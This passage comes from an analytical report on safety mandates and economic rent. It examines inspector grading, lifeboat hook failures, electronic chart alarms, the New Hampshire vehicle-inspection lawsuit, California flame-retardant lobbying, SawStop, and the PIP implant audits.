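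Since July 2026, the latest of these grades have counted toward each ship's risk profile, which port officials use to decide which ships to inspect and how often. An owner who picks a poorly graded society can expect more inspections, and so more delays. This gives owners a reason to avoid lenient societies. The societies know this, and the Polish Register of Shipping, for example, advertises its "High Performance" rank on its website.

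The grades are still only a rough measure of strictness. A society whose customers own old, badly run ships will have more detentions than an equally strict one with newer ships. Small societies can also avoid detentions by luck. If 2 percent of inspections of a society's ships lead to detention on average, it has about a 30 percent chance of no detentions in 60 inspections.

Detentions also measure faults, not accidents. It is hard to establish whether port inspections prevent accidents because officials target risky ships, so inspected ships may sink more often than others even if inspections help. *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections on the probability of casualty* (Knapp and Franses, 2007) tried to allow for this by combining inspection and casualty records with data on each ship's characteristics, and estimated that an inspection modestly reduces a ship's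 chance of a very serious casualty. The estimate depends on how well those characteristics capture the risks that officials notice, and it covers port inspections, not the societies' own work.

### Public inspection of financial auditors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must choose and pay an accounting firm to audit their accounts every year. After accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect these firms. Until then, accounting firms had mostly reviewed one another.

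Auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States are also subject to PCAOB inspection, but some countries refused to let the inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors the board could inspect with auditors it could not. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported a greater number of serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating reported profits. The two groups looked similar before inspections began, so a lasting difference between the countries is less likely to explain the result.

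*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox 2017) found that when PCAOB inspectors identified more problems in auditors' work, the auditors became more likely to criticize the financial controls of clients whose accounts contained errors. The auditors' fees also rose, presumably because they were doing more work, so an increase in their income is not necessarily rent.

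These studies mostly measure what auditors and companies report rather than what investors lose. Nervous auditors could issue more warnings without being better at spotting trouble, although signs of manipulation also fell, which suggests that nervousness is not the whole explanation. The harm in these studies is financial, so they are relevant to safety mandates mainly as evidence about how auditors respond to supervision.

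### What the four systems have in common

| | Who chooses the inspector | Can anyone check results against harm? | Who grades the inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions stations | The car's owner | Rarely, since nobody traces one car's fumes to an illness | State officials, who can revoke licenses |
| Hospital accreditors | The hospital | Yes, using deaths and readmissions, but hospitals treat different patients | State inspectors, who re-inspect a sample |
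| Classification societies | The shipowner | Partly, using casualties, which are rare | Port officials, who publish a grade for each society |
| Financial auditors | The company | Partly, using later bankruptcies and corrected accounts | The PCAOB, which inspects firms |

Clients choose the inspector in all four, so comparing them can't show how much that choice matters. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of nine auditing systems, mostly American. Governments were more involved where the potential harm was severe and the auditor needed sensitive information. In aviation, public officials help design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence while officials supervise them. The paper did not measure which arrangement works better, so the pattern shows only what governments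 have chosen.

Officials can punish lenient inspectors, as New York does with its stations, or burden their clients, as the Paris MoU does by sending more inspectors to ships certified by poorly graded societies. The second approach addresses the problem in the client-pays model more directly because it gives clients a reason to want a strict inspector, which drivers in New York lacked. A grade can give clients that reason only if it reflects the inspector's judgment, which CMS's paperwork scores did not.

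The emissions study also suggests that approving more inspectors, the usual remedy for rents, may lead to more false passes. Bennett and colleagues suggest that where customers want dishonest results, a market with few firms, high prices and rents may be better than a competitive one. But they found only that isolated stations were somewhat stricter, not that they were honest, and a station with no rivals also has little reason to be thorough. Randomly assigning inspectors, as in Gujarat, would end the competition for customers without creating a monopoly.

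## Accident records at sea: lifeboats, electronic charts and satellite radios

Governments drafted the first version of the international treaty on ship safety, the Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), in 1914, after the *Titanic* sank. IMO's *History of life-saving appliances requirements* lists the many additions since. The treaty now requires ships to carry lifeboats, electronic charts and radios that can call for help, which guarantees customers for the makers of all three. Accident investigators have recorded in detail how some of this equipment fails.

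### How a lifeboat hook opens by itself

A conventional lifeboat hangs at the ship's side from two wire ropes, one hooked to each end. Crews used to lower the boat onto the water and unhook both ends by hand, which was dangerous in waves or if the ship was still moving. SOLAS therefore required ships built after July 1, 1986 to have on-load release hooks, which open even while the ropes are carrying the boat's weight.

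In *Development of Lifeboat Design*, a study for Britain's coastguard agency, Peachey and Pollard (2006) explain how a lifeboat's release hook works. The moving part of the hook turns on a pin. The boat's weight pulls the pin down while the rope pulls the hook up, and together these forces tend to turn the hook open. A half-round piece of metal, the cam, blocks the hook's tail and keeps it shut. When the person steering the boat pulls a lever, a cable turns the cam aside and the hook opens.

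In many designs the tail also pushes the cam toward its open position, and only the cable holds the cam still:

Turning force on the cam = push from the hook's tail × distance from the cam's center

Suppose, for illustration, that a push of 10,000 newtons acts 2 millimeters from the center. It produces a turning force of 20 newton-meters, which the cable can resist. If the crew only partly closed the hook after the last drill, the distance might be 10 millimeters and the turning force 100 newton-meters. Worn parts have a similar effect. The hook may then open at any time before the boat next reaches the water. If both hooks open, the boat falls into the sea, and if only one opens, the boat swings down and either hangs by the other end or tears loose and falls.

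Peachey and Pollard called such hooks unstable and blamed them for almost all the more serious accidents. They thought better training could not solve the problem, because tired crews working in the cold and dark will always make some mistakes. Safer hooks already existed. A Canadian team, funded by its government and the offshore oil industry, had designed one that the boat's weight holds shut.

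### Why crews have to practice

A crew that has never launched its lifeboat may fail to do so when the ship is sinking, and parts that nobody moves tend to seize up. SOLAS therefore requires the crew to launch each lifeboat and maneuver it in the water at least once every three months. Over 25 years that comes to 100 launches, most likely without a real evacuation. Yet manufacturers told Peachey and Pollard that the rules mainly specify lifeboat equipment for one use in an emergency. They suggested that a hook might go through up to 50 releases, and that no more than about 20 should be under load.

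Drills also put seafarers in lifeboats, where a faulty hook can kill them. The surveyors' institute IIMS reports in *Lifeboat Incidents* that more than 98 percent of lifeboat incidents happen during drills, maintenance, inspections or training. Drills are far more common than evacuations, so this figure does not mean that a drill is more dangerous than an evacuation.

### Counting the dead and the saved

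The Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), which investigates shipping accidents for the British government, searched ten years of its records for its *Review of Lifeboat and Launching Systems' Accidents* (2001) and found 125 lifeboat incidents, which killed 12 seafarers and injured 87. All of these deaths and injuries happened during training or testing. Another 73 seafarers died in other kinds of accidents, so about one death in seven involved a lifeboat. Hooks caused 11 of the lifeboat incidents and seven of the deaths, while winches caused 32 incidents and no deaths.

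The largest count of deaths and injuries involving lifeboats comes from InterManager, a trade association of ship management companies. *Reducing lifeboat risks*, by its secretary general, Szymanski, reports 420 deaths (about ten a year), 346 serious injuries and 116 minor injuries since 1981. Szymanski's later article, *Why lifeboat safety must be taken seriously*, gives "some 540" deaths. That may be a mix-up with the 538 incidents, including 50 near misses, that InterManager reported to IMO in 2024.

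Only 19 percent of those 538 incidents appear in IMO's official database. InterManager's list is also incomplete. It has almost one death per accident, compared with about one per ten incidents in the British records, so it probably misses most accidents in which nobody died. It may also miss some deaths, particularly on ships whose governments rarely publish investigations.

Other estimates are too high. Peachey and Pollard put the risk at 0.006 to 0.02 deaths per ship per year and called it intolerable by British workplace standards. They calculated it from the accidents of two shipowners that had had no lifeboat deaths, assuming a fixed ratio of deaths to injuries or incidents. One manufacturer told them that up to 60,000 ships carried lifeboats. At their rate, 360 to 1,200 people would die on those ships every year, compared with about ten in InterManager's records. The British limit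 of one death per 1,000 also applies to each person, not each ship. Divided among a crew of 20, their figures are at or below that limit.

Nobody has a comparable count of the people lifeboats have saved. Australian investigators, quoted by The Nautical Institute, wrote that lifeboats "have saved many lives over the years" but gave no number. When MAIB did its review, neither Britain nor Australia had any record of a ship's crew or passengers escaping by lifeboat in an emergency. MAIB did know of foreign cases, including the cruise ship *Sun Vista*, which sank off Malaysia in 1999 after everyone aboard escaped in calm weather.

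More than 1,000 people were on the *Sun Vista*. If they would have died without lifeboats, that one evacuation saved more people than the 420 whom InterManager has recorded as killed. But inflatable liferafts might have saved them too, so lifeboats in particular could have saved anywhere from none to all of them. MAIB doubted that ships still needed boats that can travel long distances, since a ship in trouble can now call for help by satellite, and it asked IMO to study whether lifeboats were still worth having.

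### What owners had to buy after the accidents

Oil companies surveyed lifeboat accidents in 1994 and found 92 incidents. A second industry survey in 2000 repeated many of the same recommendations. The IMO responded in stages over the following two decades.

| Step | New purchase for shipowners | Evidence that risk fell |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and launches without people aboard, 2006–2009 | None | Fewer people exposed, and reports of fewer drill accidents |
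| Pins or straps that stop the boat falling | One for each hook | The same reports, which cannot separate the two measures |
| Servicing by authorized staff, 2006 and 2020 | Yearly and five-yearly visits | Poor maintenance contributed to many accidents, but no before-and-after count |
| Replacement of unsafe hooks, 2014–2019 | New or modified hooks | Targets the main cause of deaths, but no before-and-after count |

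Keeping crews out of lifeboats during inspections and drills is the cheapest safety measure and the easiest to justify, because nobody is inside if the boat falls. IMO's *Prevention of accidents involving lifeboats* says that since July 2006 crews have been able to do weekly and monthly inspections without anyone in the boat. In 2009 IMO's safety committee agreed that crews need not be aboard during a launch unless the captain thinks it necessary. TradeWinds reported in 2014 that drill accidents had fallen since some owners began launching empty boats and others fitted straps, though it gave no figures. One owner warned Peachey and Pollard that crew might instead have to climb down ladders to reach the boat. Another said that crews were losing experience and that some had refused to board.

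Servicing was worth more to vendors, and IMO's 2003 guidelines reserved the yearly and five-yearly work for staff authorized by the equipment's manufacturer. The Motorship's *Lifeboats* describes the accompanying changes to SOLAS as largely the product of "close co-operation" between IMO and the International Lifesaving Appliance Manufacturers' Association (ILAMA). ILAMA's chairman, Ove Roessland, who ran the lifeboat maker Schat-Harding, argued that untrained people were servicing hooks badly or not at all. Investigators had found the same problem, so the rule did have a safety purpose. But a company that serviced lifeboats complained to Peachey and Pollard that the guidelines would tie owners to one manufacturer, and it wanted independent firms to be eligible.

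That restriction could have let manufacturers earn economic rent, but the 2020 rules made national authorities responsible for authorizing service companies, so independent firms can qualify. Comparing service prices before and after 2020 might show how much manufacturers gained from the earlier restriction.

The largest new sale was of replacement lifeboat hooks. Under IMO's *Guidelines for Evaluation and Replacement of Lifeboat Release and Retrieval Systems*, owners whose hooks failed a new standard had to replace or modify them at the first scheduled dry-docking after July 1, 2014, and by July 1, 2019 at the latest. Manufacturers assessed their own designs. The supplier Survitec (2018) cited IMO figures that just over half of the 160 hook designs on the market met the standard and another 30 percent would after modification, leaving fewer than one in five to be replaced entirely. These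 are shares of designs, not lifeboats, so they do not show how many hooks vendors sold.

Splash247's *Harding* (2014) called the rule on lifeboat hooks "all good news" for Harding, the company formed by a merger of Schat-Harding and a rival. A manufacturer could therefore profit from replacing dangerous hooks it had sold. But Survitec offered to fit its own hooks to any lifeboat, so owners had a choice of supplier, and competition may have kept excess profits low.

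Competition hadn't made the original hooks safe. One manufacturer told Peachey and Pollard that profit margins were very low and that makers had little reason to exceed the minimum standard. Shipyards increasingly bought the whole lifeboat outfit as a package and chose the cheapest one that met the rules, and the seafarers who would use it had no say.

Competition among sellers had also produced many designs of lifeboat hooks, and seafarers who moved between ships kept encountering unfamiliar ones, which made the equipment harder to use safely. The international seafarers' union federation wanted no more than two or three designs.

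The insurer Maritime Mutual (2019) said accidents were still happening regularly despite the new hooks. Its examples included two tanker crew members lost in February 2019, when a lifeboat released unexpectedly. That was five months before the final deadline, so the ship may still have had old hooks. Researchers would need deaths per launch for old and new hooks to judge the new standard, and nobody appears to have published those figures.

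Parts may also not work together even if each one is approved. DNV's *Accidents with life saving appliances still occur* describes a damaged rescue-boat hook in an installation where every component had a valid certificate. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB, 2015) found that the classification society Bureau Veritas had approved the wires used in simulated launches without allowing for the shock on the wires when they stop a falling boat.

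### Electronic charts that officers silence

An electronic chart display and information system (ECDIS) shows a ship's position on a digital chart and can warn of shallow water ahead. Between 2012 and 2018, IMO phased in a requirement for most large ships to carry one. To find out why ships with these systems kept running aground, MAIB and its Danish counterpart, DMAIB, interviewed 155 users and watched officers at work on 31 ships in European waters between February and July 2018.

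Users agreed that the ship's live position on electronic charts was a major contribution to safety. Officers no longer had to work out the position and plot it on paper, which gave some of them more time to look out of the window. But MAIB's *Collaborative study on the application and usability of ECDIS published* (2021) reports that most operators disabled the alarms or ignored the alerts.

A central function of an electronic chart system is the safety contour, a line that separates water deep enough for the ship from water that is too shallow. The system can draw this line only where the chart already has a depth contour. If a ship needs 12 meters and the chart has contours at 10 and 20, the system uses 20 and marks the usable water between 12 and 20 meters as unsafe. Near a port the alarms may then sound constantly, while a pilot is giving instructions and the officers need to concentrate.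 The Danish Maritime Accident Investigation Board (DMAIB) found that some crews muted the alarms, and that some disconnected the sounders when they could not mute them.

Disabling the electronic chart's alarm is dangerous at night on a quiet coast, when it could alert an officer who has lost track of the ship. In 2011 the *CSL Thames* ran aground off Scotland after the officer on watch turned toward shallow water to avoid another vessel. He wasn't monitoring the electronic chart, somebody had disabled its audible alarm, and the safety contour was wrong for the ship. In 2013 the officer on the *Dart* fell asleep off Norway, and the alarm wasn't working.

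Most users of electronic charts could operate the basic functions but struggled to explain the safety settings. Their general training typically lasted 40 hours, and some learned their own ship's system mainly by using it. Menus differed between manufacturers, as lifeboat hooks did, but few officers reported trouble when switching systems.

The electronic chart requirement created business beyond the first sale. Ships need chart updates and officers need courses. In 2017, a new standard for displaying charts slowed some older systems so badly that operators had to replace them. Some operators, though, saved money on paper charts. The investigators did not study prices or profits, so their work cannot show whether suppliers earned excess profits.

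Fixed technical standards may also have held the product back. Officers compared their small screens unfavorably with the tablets that harbor pilots carry, but larger screens for monitoring the route still seemed not to be permitted. DMAIB also found disagreement about how officers should check the satellite position. Many liked to lay the radar picture over the chart, which shows at a glance whether the two match. Some inspectors did not accept this, and one objection was that an overlay is hard to audit. Officers on some ships therefore plotted positions by hand on the screen, which is slower but leaves a record. This is a small example of Power's warning that organizations may reorganize work around what auditors can check.

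The study describes how officers use electronic charts but does not measure how often the charts help. The investigators selected past groundings in which the electronic chart had played a part, and they interviewed only people on ships in European waters. They did not estimate whether groundings became rarer after the systems became compulsory.

### One satellite network, then two

Lifeboat hooks and electronic charts have many makers, but until 2020 Inmarsat was the only recognized satellite network for ships' distress calls. The Global Maritime Distress and Safety System, which IMO phased in between 1992 and 1999, requires ships to carry radio equipment suited to the waters they sail in. On the open ocean, a ship can use either long-range radio or a satellite terminal.

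Governments had created Inmarsat in 1979 as an international organization to provide satellite communications for ships, so writing it into the rules did not at first favor a private company. Inmarsat became a private company in 1999 but still had to provide the distress service under the supervision of an intergovernmental body. SOLAS continued to name Inmarsat and to define one sea area by the coverage of its satellites. By 2007 IMO had adopted criteria under which other operators could apply to provide the service, but a competitor needed a working global network, proof of its reliability and IMO's approval.

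The United States submitted the American company Iridium's application to IMO in 2013. IMO recognized the service in 2018, and ships could use it for distress calls from December 2020. IMO also replaced Inmarsat's name in the treaty with a general term for recognized satellite services. Inmarsat's satellites sit above the equator and cannot reach the highest latitudes, while Iridium's pass over the poles. Ships in polar waters therefore gained a satellite option, and other ships gained a choice of supplier. The agencies that issue weather and navigation warnings took on extra work because they have to send them over more than one network.

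Inmarsat's position could have let it earn rent, meaning profits above the competitive level, but owners could choose long-range radio instead, several manufacturers made Inmarsat terminals, and Inmarsat did not charge for distress calls. Any rent more likely came from selling other communications to ships that already had its equipment. If terminal or airtime prices fell after Iridium entered, that would be evidence of such rent, provided researchers could separate the fall from the general decline in satellite prices.

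### Manufacturers at IMO

Only governments can adopt IMO rules. Trade associations, unions and environmental groups with consultative status can attend meetings, submit papers and speak, but cannot vote. Lifeboat makers take part through ILAMA, and marine electronics companies have their own association. Company employees can also attend as members of a national delegation.

In 2018 the anti-corruption group Transparency International called for reform of IMO. According to *Better balanced representation in the IMO forum* (Kang, 2019), the group criticized the disproportionate influence of industry, the weak accountability of delegates, and the power of a few countries that register many ships. Panama alone paid 19.3 percent of member contributions to IMO's budget. Much of the criticism concerned greenhouse gases, where shipowners had reason to want weaker rules. Equipment makers may want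 stricter ones, so "industry" can include companies with opposing interests.

In a master's dissertation, Kang also gives the defense that an organization regulating shipping can hardly avoid consulting the people who know ships. He points to the International Labour Organization, where governments, employers and workers all have formal representation, as a possible model for balancing private interests. Roessland's more specific defense was that manufacturers cannot control how crews treat equipment after the sale, and that better maintenance "can only be achieved through good regulation".

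Peachey and Pollard concluded that manufacturers were best placed to design safer hooks, and they could not build their planned model of accident risk without the makers' technical data. The makers' international association, which Peachey and Pollard do not name, sent their questionnaire to its members twice, but no maker of ships' lifeboats replied. When the two researchers approached seven companies directly, they got one brief response and some phone calls. The makers had an effective channel to the regulator, but they did little to help a government study of fatal accidents involving their products.

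Even so, the record does not meet the strict test for capture that Carpenter and Moss propose. Manufacturers gained from compulsory servicing, but maintenance really was poor, and the rule may have served the public as well. Manufacturers also did not always get their way. In 2014 IMO was about to make detailed servicing standards mandatory, and the main manufacturers had already expanded their service operations. According to TradeWinds, the standards went back to a subcommittee because the classification societies, backed by the Bahamas, Panama and Liberia, raised an objection about tests of free-fall lifeboats. The standards did not take effect until 2020.

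### The accidents that never happened

Accident files record only failures, so they always make required equipment look worse than it is. The better the equipment works, the fewer of its effects appear in them. The files include the lifeboat that fell and the *CSL Thames* accident. They leave out the crew whose lifeboat practice later helped them escape, and the officer who saw on the screen that the ship was drifting toward a sandbank and turned away.

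Satellite distress calls are a partial exception, because rescue centers log them. Researchers could count the people rescued after a satellite alert, but they would still have to judge how many would have survived by using long-range radio or hailing a passing ship.

Lifeboats are the hardest to judge from accident records, because their main benefit may come from a few disasters decades apart. Forty years of records give a fairly steady rate of about ten drill deaths a year, but if no large passenger ship sank far from help in that time, they would contain almost no evidence of how many people lifeboats would save in such a sinking.

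## Court, company and lobbying records

Court filings, tax returns and lobbying disclosures often show who asked the government to require a piece of safety equipment and what anyone earned from it, because the law requires people to disclose things they would otherwise keep private. Accident files seldom contain this information. For instance, an American company that sues in federal court to save a mandate must first convince the judge that it stands to lose something, so it usually has to estimate how much.

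These records usually give a vendor's revenue but not its profit, so they can't establish rent without other evidence. In court, each side submits what helps its case, and the judge decides whether somebody broke a law or a contract, which may have little to do with whether anyone is safer.

### New Hampshire ends its car inspections

New Hampshire used to require a yearly inspection with two parts, a safety check and an emissions check that read the car's onboard computer. Garages did the work, but one company, a subsidiary of the Kentucky firm Gordon-Darby, supplied their equipment and stickers and ran the database of results. It had held the job since the state first awarded it in 2004. The state paid it nothing, and all its income came from fees that garages paid for each test, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire in *Gordon-Darby Holdings, Inc. v. NH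 Department of Safety, Commissioner et al* (2026).

In June 2025 Governor Kelly Ayotte signed a law ending New Hampshire's vehicle inspections on January 31, 2026. NHPR's *Appeals court halts lower-court ruling that NH continue vehicle inspections* (2026) reports that auto mechanics and car dealers had testified that the program promoted safety, while motorists objected to the visits and to costly repairs. Many drivers skipped inspections before the deadline, although the law still required them. Inspections were 10 percent below the previous year's figure in July and 33 percent below it by November.

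In September the state told Gordon-Darby's subsidiary that it would end the contract, which was due to run through 2026. Gordon-Darby sued the state's safety and environment commissioners on December 8. It estimated that the subsidiary would lose about $4.1 million in revenue through 2026, on top of about $350,000 already lost as drivers stopped coming. The state did not dispute the figures.

The records show that the company had a strong motive, but not that it earned economic rent. Jonathan Adler, a law professor who thought the suit legally unsound, called the contract "lucrative" in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. But the $4.1 million is revenue, from which the company had to cover its costs. It had also won the contract three times in competitive bidding, which should have held its fees down, though it faced no competition between tenders.

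### The clean-air argument

Gordon-Darby sued under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, which lets private parties sue over certain violations. It did not argue that inspections prevent crashes.

The Act requires each state to have a plan for meeting federal air-quality standards. The plan becomes binding federal law once the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves it, and the state then needs the agency's permission to change it. New Hampshire's plan included the emissions tests. *Commitment Letter Regarding NH State Implementation Plan Revision* (2026), from the state's environment department (NHDES), confirms that the state's ozone plan for 2023 to 2032 listed the tests as a control measure for the area around Portsmouth and Manchester. The state did not ask the EPA for permission to drop the tests until December 24, 2025, five weeks before they were due to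 end.

The company had a good legal case. Both sides agreed that New Hampshire would violate the Act on January 31 unless the EPA approved the change first. The company could also cite the state's own earlier filings, which had estimated that the program reduced nitrogen oxides, volatile organic compounds and carbon monoxide, according to *Former State Vehicle Inspection Contractor Plans New Lawsuit* (Colson, 2026).

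Catherine Beahm, a New Hampshire regulator, told NHPR (2025) that her agency's modeling showed the state would not contribute to excess emissions in the region without the emissions tests. New Hampshire had to run them partly because it belongs to the Ozone Transport Region, a group of northeastern states that must take measures against ozone even where they already meet the standards. The tests may remove some pollution, and the state may still meet the federal limits without them. Neither claim is based on measurements of the air before and after the tests ended.

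### Injunction, stay and a new suit

On January 27, 2026, Judge Landya McCafferty ordered the state to keep the program running until the EPA approved its end. The commissioners then asked the Executive Council, an elected body that approves state contracts, to extend Gordon-Darby's contract by 60 days. The council refused by three votes to two. With no vendor, the state suspended inspections.

On March 13 Gordon-Darby asked the judge to hold the commissioners in contempt for failing to restart inspections. A week later the state invited bids for a new vendor, but only for emissions tests, and Gordon-Darby argued that this was not enough. On April 29 the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire refused to find contempt, ruling that the commissioners were making diligent efforts to comply and that the request for bids could leave out the safety checks because the state's federal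 plan did not include them. The clean-air law could therefore protect the emissions tests but not the safety checks, which the mechanics had defended in the legislature.

The next day the federal appeals court in Boston suspended the injunction, without considering whether the inspections clean the air. Its order, reproduced on FindLaw as *Gordon-Darby Holdings, Inc. v. Quinn*, relied on the timing of the suit. The Act allows suits against anyone alleged "to be in violation," but the inspections were still running when the company sued in December 2025. The judges also noted that restarting the program would not restore the company's contract, so the company stood to lose only a chance to bid for a new one.

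Gordon-Darby withdrew its suit on May 7, arguing that the timing problem was resolved because the state was now plainly in violation. It said it would sue again in July after giving the required 60 days' notice. The state still appealed in June (Climate Litigation Database, *Gordon-Darby Holdings, Inc. v. NH Department of Safety, Commissioner*). *Wilton woman sues over end to NH vehicle inspections* (Bookman, 2026) reports that Marilyn Jonas, a resident with asthma, brought her own suit in July, saying she had noticed worse air since the checks stopped. Unlike Gordon-Darby, Jonas had no contract to protect, though one person's impression is weak evidence about air quality.

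The EPA may make these suits pointless. In August it proposed to let New Hampshire leave the ozone region and to conditionally approve the end of the tests. It hoped to decide by the end of the year instead of taking the 18 months the law allows (EPA, 2026). *At Zeldin Visit, New Hampshire Republicans Celebrate End of Vehicle Inspections* (DeWitt, 2026) reports that the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, visited the state at the end of September to celebrate with Republican lawmakers, though he still had 400 pages of public comments to review. If the approval becomes final, the clean-air argument for keeping the tests will lose its legal basis, regardless of whether the tests reduced pollution.

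New Hampshire's crash records over the next few years will be more useful than the court file for judging the safety checks, but because the state is so small, they will have the same problem with low numbers as New Jersey's.

### California's furniture and the flame-retardant makers

Gordon-Darby sued under its own name, while the makers of flame retardants worked through a group whose name did not indicate who funded it.

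In 1975 California adopted Technical Bulletin 117, which required the foam inside upholstered furniture to resist a small open flame for 12 seconds. The cheapest way to pass was to mix flame retardants into the foam, though the rule did not mention chemicals. Many manufacturers did so for furniture sold nationwide to avoid making a separate line for one state. When the chemist Heather Stapleton and colleagues tested foam from 102 American couches in 2012, they found flame retardants in 85 percent of them.

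By then scientists had linked some of these chemicals to hormonal and developmental problems, and California legislators had introduced several bills to change the rule. The bills failed. *Environmental Health News* calculated in 2011 that the industry had spent at least $23 million over five years on lobbying and campaign donations in the state.

One of the loudest opponents of the bills was Citizens for Fire Safety, which described itself as a coalition that included fire professionals, doctors and community activists. In 2012 the *Chicago Tribune* reviewed the group's tax and lobbying filings and found that its only members were the three largest makers of flame retardants, Albemarle, Chemtura and ICL Industrial Products. Their dues had provided almost all of its roughly $17 million in income from 2008 to 2010. Its best-known witness, a retired burn surgeon, had told lawmakers about babies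 who burned to death on cushions or pillows without flame retardants. The reporters found no record of such cases, and it later emerged that the group had paid him $240,000. In Yandle's theory, businesses that profit from a rule need others to make the moral case for it, and here the businesses paid for that case themselves.

The filings show who wanted the rule and how they campaigned for it. But a company may use a dishonest witness to defend a product that works, so the filings don't show that treated furniture was any more dangerous in a fire, which only fire tests could settle.

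The industry often cited a 1988 study by a federal laboratory, which compared rooms containing treated and untreated products and found that treatment gave people about 15 times as long to escape. Vytenis Babrauskas, the study's lead author, later complained that the industry had misused it, because the samples contained far more retardant than an ordinary couch. In 2012 the Consumer Product Safety Commission set fire to full-size chairs and found that foam treated to meet the California standard gave no practically significant improvement over untreated foam. A fire-resistant barrier between the cover and the foam worked much better.

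The likely reason is that the California test held a small flame against bare foam. In a real fire the fabric usually catches first, and the fire is much bigger than the test flame by the time it reaches the foam. Many fatal furniture fires also begin with a smoldering cigarette, which an open-flame test doesn't imitate.

California replaced the rule with one that, since January 2015, has required furniture sold there to resist a smoldering cigarette. Most manufacturers can meet this standard with the right fabric and no added chemicals. Chemtura sued, arguing that state law also required protection against open flames, and lost in 2014. In 2018 the legislature banned most flame retardants in new furniture from 2020. Since June 2021, a federal law has applied California's newer standard nationwide.

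Chemtura's objection had some merit, since the new test does not cover candles or lighters. If dropping the open-flame requirement has led to deaths, they would be hard to detect in fire statistics, which also reflect the fall in smoking and the spread of smoke alarms. But the old rule seems to have provided very little safety in return for the chemicals it put in people's homes. It belongs in the bottom row of the four possible results, where risk does not fall. The column is less certain, because the filings show what the three companies spent but not what they earned from California's rule. Their spending suggests that the rule earned them extra money, since companies rarely spend millions of dollars defending a market that doesn't.

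### A saw that stops when it touches skin

The table-saw case is nearly the reverse, because the product works and its inventor openly stood to profit from a mandate.

In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, invented a way to stop a saw blade when it touches a person. His saw sends a small electrical signal through the blade. Skin conducts electricity much better than dry wood, so a touch changes the signal, and a spring then drives a block of aluminum into the teeth. The blade stops within about five thousandths of a second and drops below the table. The user usually gets a nick instead of losing a finger, but then has to buy a new brake cartridge and often a new blade.

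Gass offered the invention to the large toolmakers, asking for a royalty of up to 8 percent of the wholesale price. None adopted it, and he and his partners founded SawStop to make the saws themselves. In 2003 they petitioned the CPSC to require this kind of technology on all table saws.

The agency moved slowly, but its estimates favored him. When it proposed a rule in 2017, it estimated that there were 54,800 medically treated blade injuries a year, including more than 4,000 amputations, at a cost to society of $4.06 billion.

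$4.06 billion ÷ 54,800 ≈ $74,000 per injury

| | CPSC's estimate per year, 2017 |
|---|---|
| Benefits of the rule | $970 million to $2.45 billion |
| Costs of the rule | $170 million to $345 million |
| Net benefits | $625 million to $2.3 billion |

In 2023 the CPSC revised the net benefits to between $1.28 billion and $2.32 billion. The injury count is solid because it comes from a national sample of hospital emergency rooms. The benefit is a forecast, which the agency made by multiplying the existing toll by the share of injuries it expected the device to prevent. It did not compare injuries among people who had saws with the device and people who didn't. A large part of the $74,000 is also an allowance for pain and suffering, which is real but hard to price. Even so, the device acts directly on the hazard, and the rule would be worthwhile unless the benefits were overstated several times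 over. The industry had already voluntarily adopted a simpler measure, a better blade guard, but the CPSC found no fall in injuries afterwards, probably because many users take guards off.

Toolmakers objected, with good evidence, that the rule would give Gass a monopoly. In 2015 Bosch introduced a rival saw that dropped the blade out of the way without destroying it. SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission, which found that Bosch had infringed its patents and barred imports of the saws in 2017. SawStop could therefore already keep other sellers out, and a mandate would also have guaranteed it customers. The CPSC also expected that the cheapest saws, then about $129, could more than double in price, which would push some hobbyists out of the market or back to old saws with no protection.

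A rough calculation suggests how large the rent might have been. If toolmakers sold 500,000 saws a year at an average wholesale price of $300 (both round numbers) and paid the full royalty:

500,000 × $300 × 8% = $12 million a year

That is about 2 percent of the lowest estimate of net benefits. SawStop could have taken much more by refusing to license the patents or charging more for them once buyers had no alternative. Under a rule like this, the rent depends heavily on the license terms, which the government could have settled before it made the purchase compulsory.

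In February 2024 SawStop, by then part of a German tool group, told the CPSC that it would give up a key patent, due to last until 2033, if the proposed table saw safety rule took effect. Competitors replied that SawStop held many other patents. The offer weakens the argument that SawStop supported the rule only to profit from its patents, although with a twenty-year head start the company could still have expected to do well under the rule.

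Carlos Osorio, a flooring installer who badly injured his hand on a Ryobi saw, sued its maker in Boston, arguing that the company had chosen not to use an existing safer design. Gass testified for him. In 2010 the jury found Osorio partly at fault but awarded him $1.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the verdict the next year. Gass has long alleged that toolmakers argued that if they all held out, none of them would look negligent. They deny having agreed on anything.

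The CPSC withdrew the proposed rule in 2025. Americans can still buy a saw that stops on contact with skin, but most buy cheaper saws without the feature. That may be a reasonable choice for a hobbyist, but it is harder to defend when someone else chooses the saw for an employee or a student.

### PIP breast implants

A safety mandate required the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) to undergo inspection, and the courts spent more than a decade deciding what the inspector had owed to patients.

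To put the CE mark on its breast implants, PIP needed certification from a notified body, and it chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company. For most of the 2000s PIP filled many of its implants with a cheap industrial silicone not approved for use in the body. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then some 300,000 women in about 65 countries had PIP implants. A British expert group led by Bruce Keogh estimated in 2012 that 15 to 30 percent of them ruptured within ten years, compared with 10 to 14 percent for other brands. The group found no evidence that the gel caused cancer.

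TÜV Rheinland had to examine the design documents, approve the company's quality system and visit from time to time to check that PIP was keeping to it. EU law allowed unannounced visits but did not clearly require them, and it did not oblige the certifier to test implants. TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008 and announced all of them. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the auditors, which was easy because they gave notice. The documents the auditors checked described an approved medical gel. Power had warned of this kind of audit in 1997.

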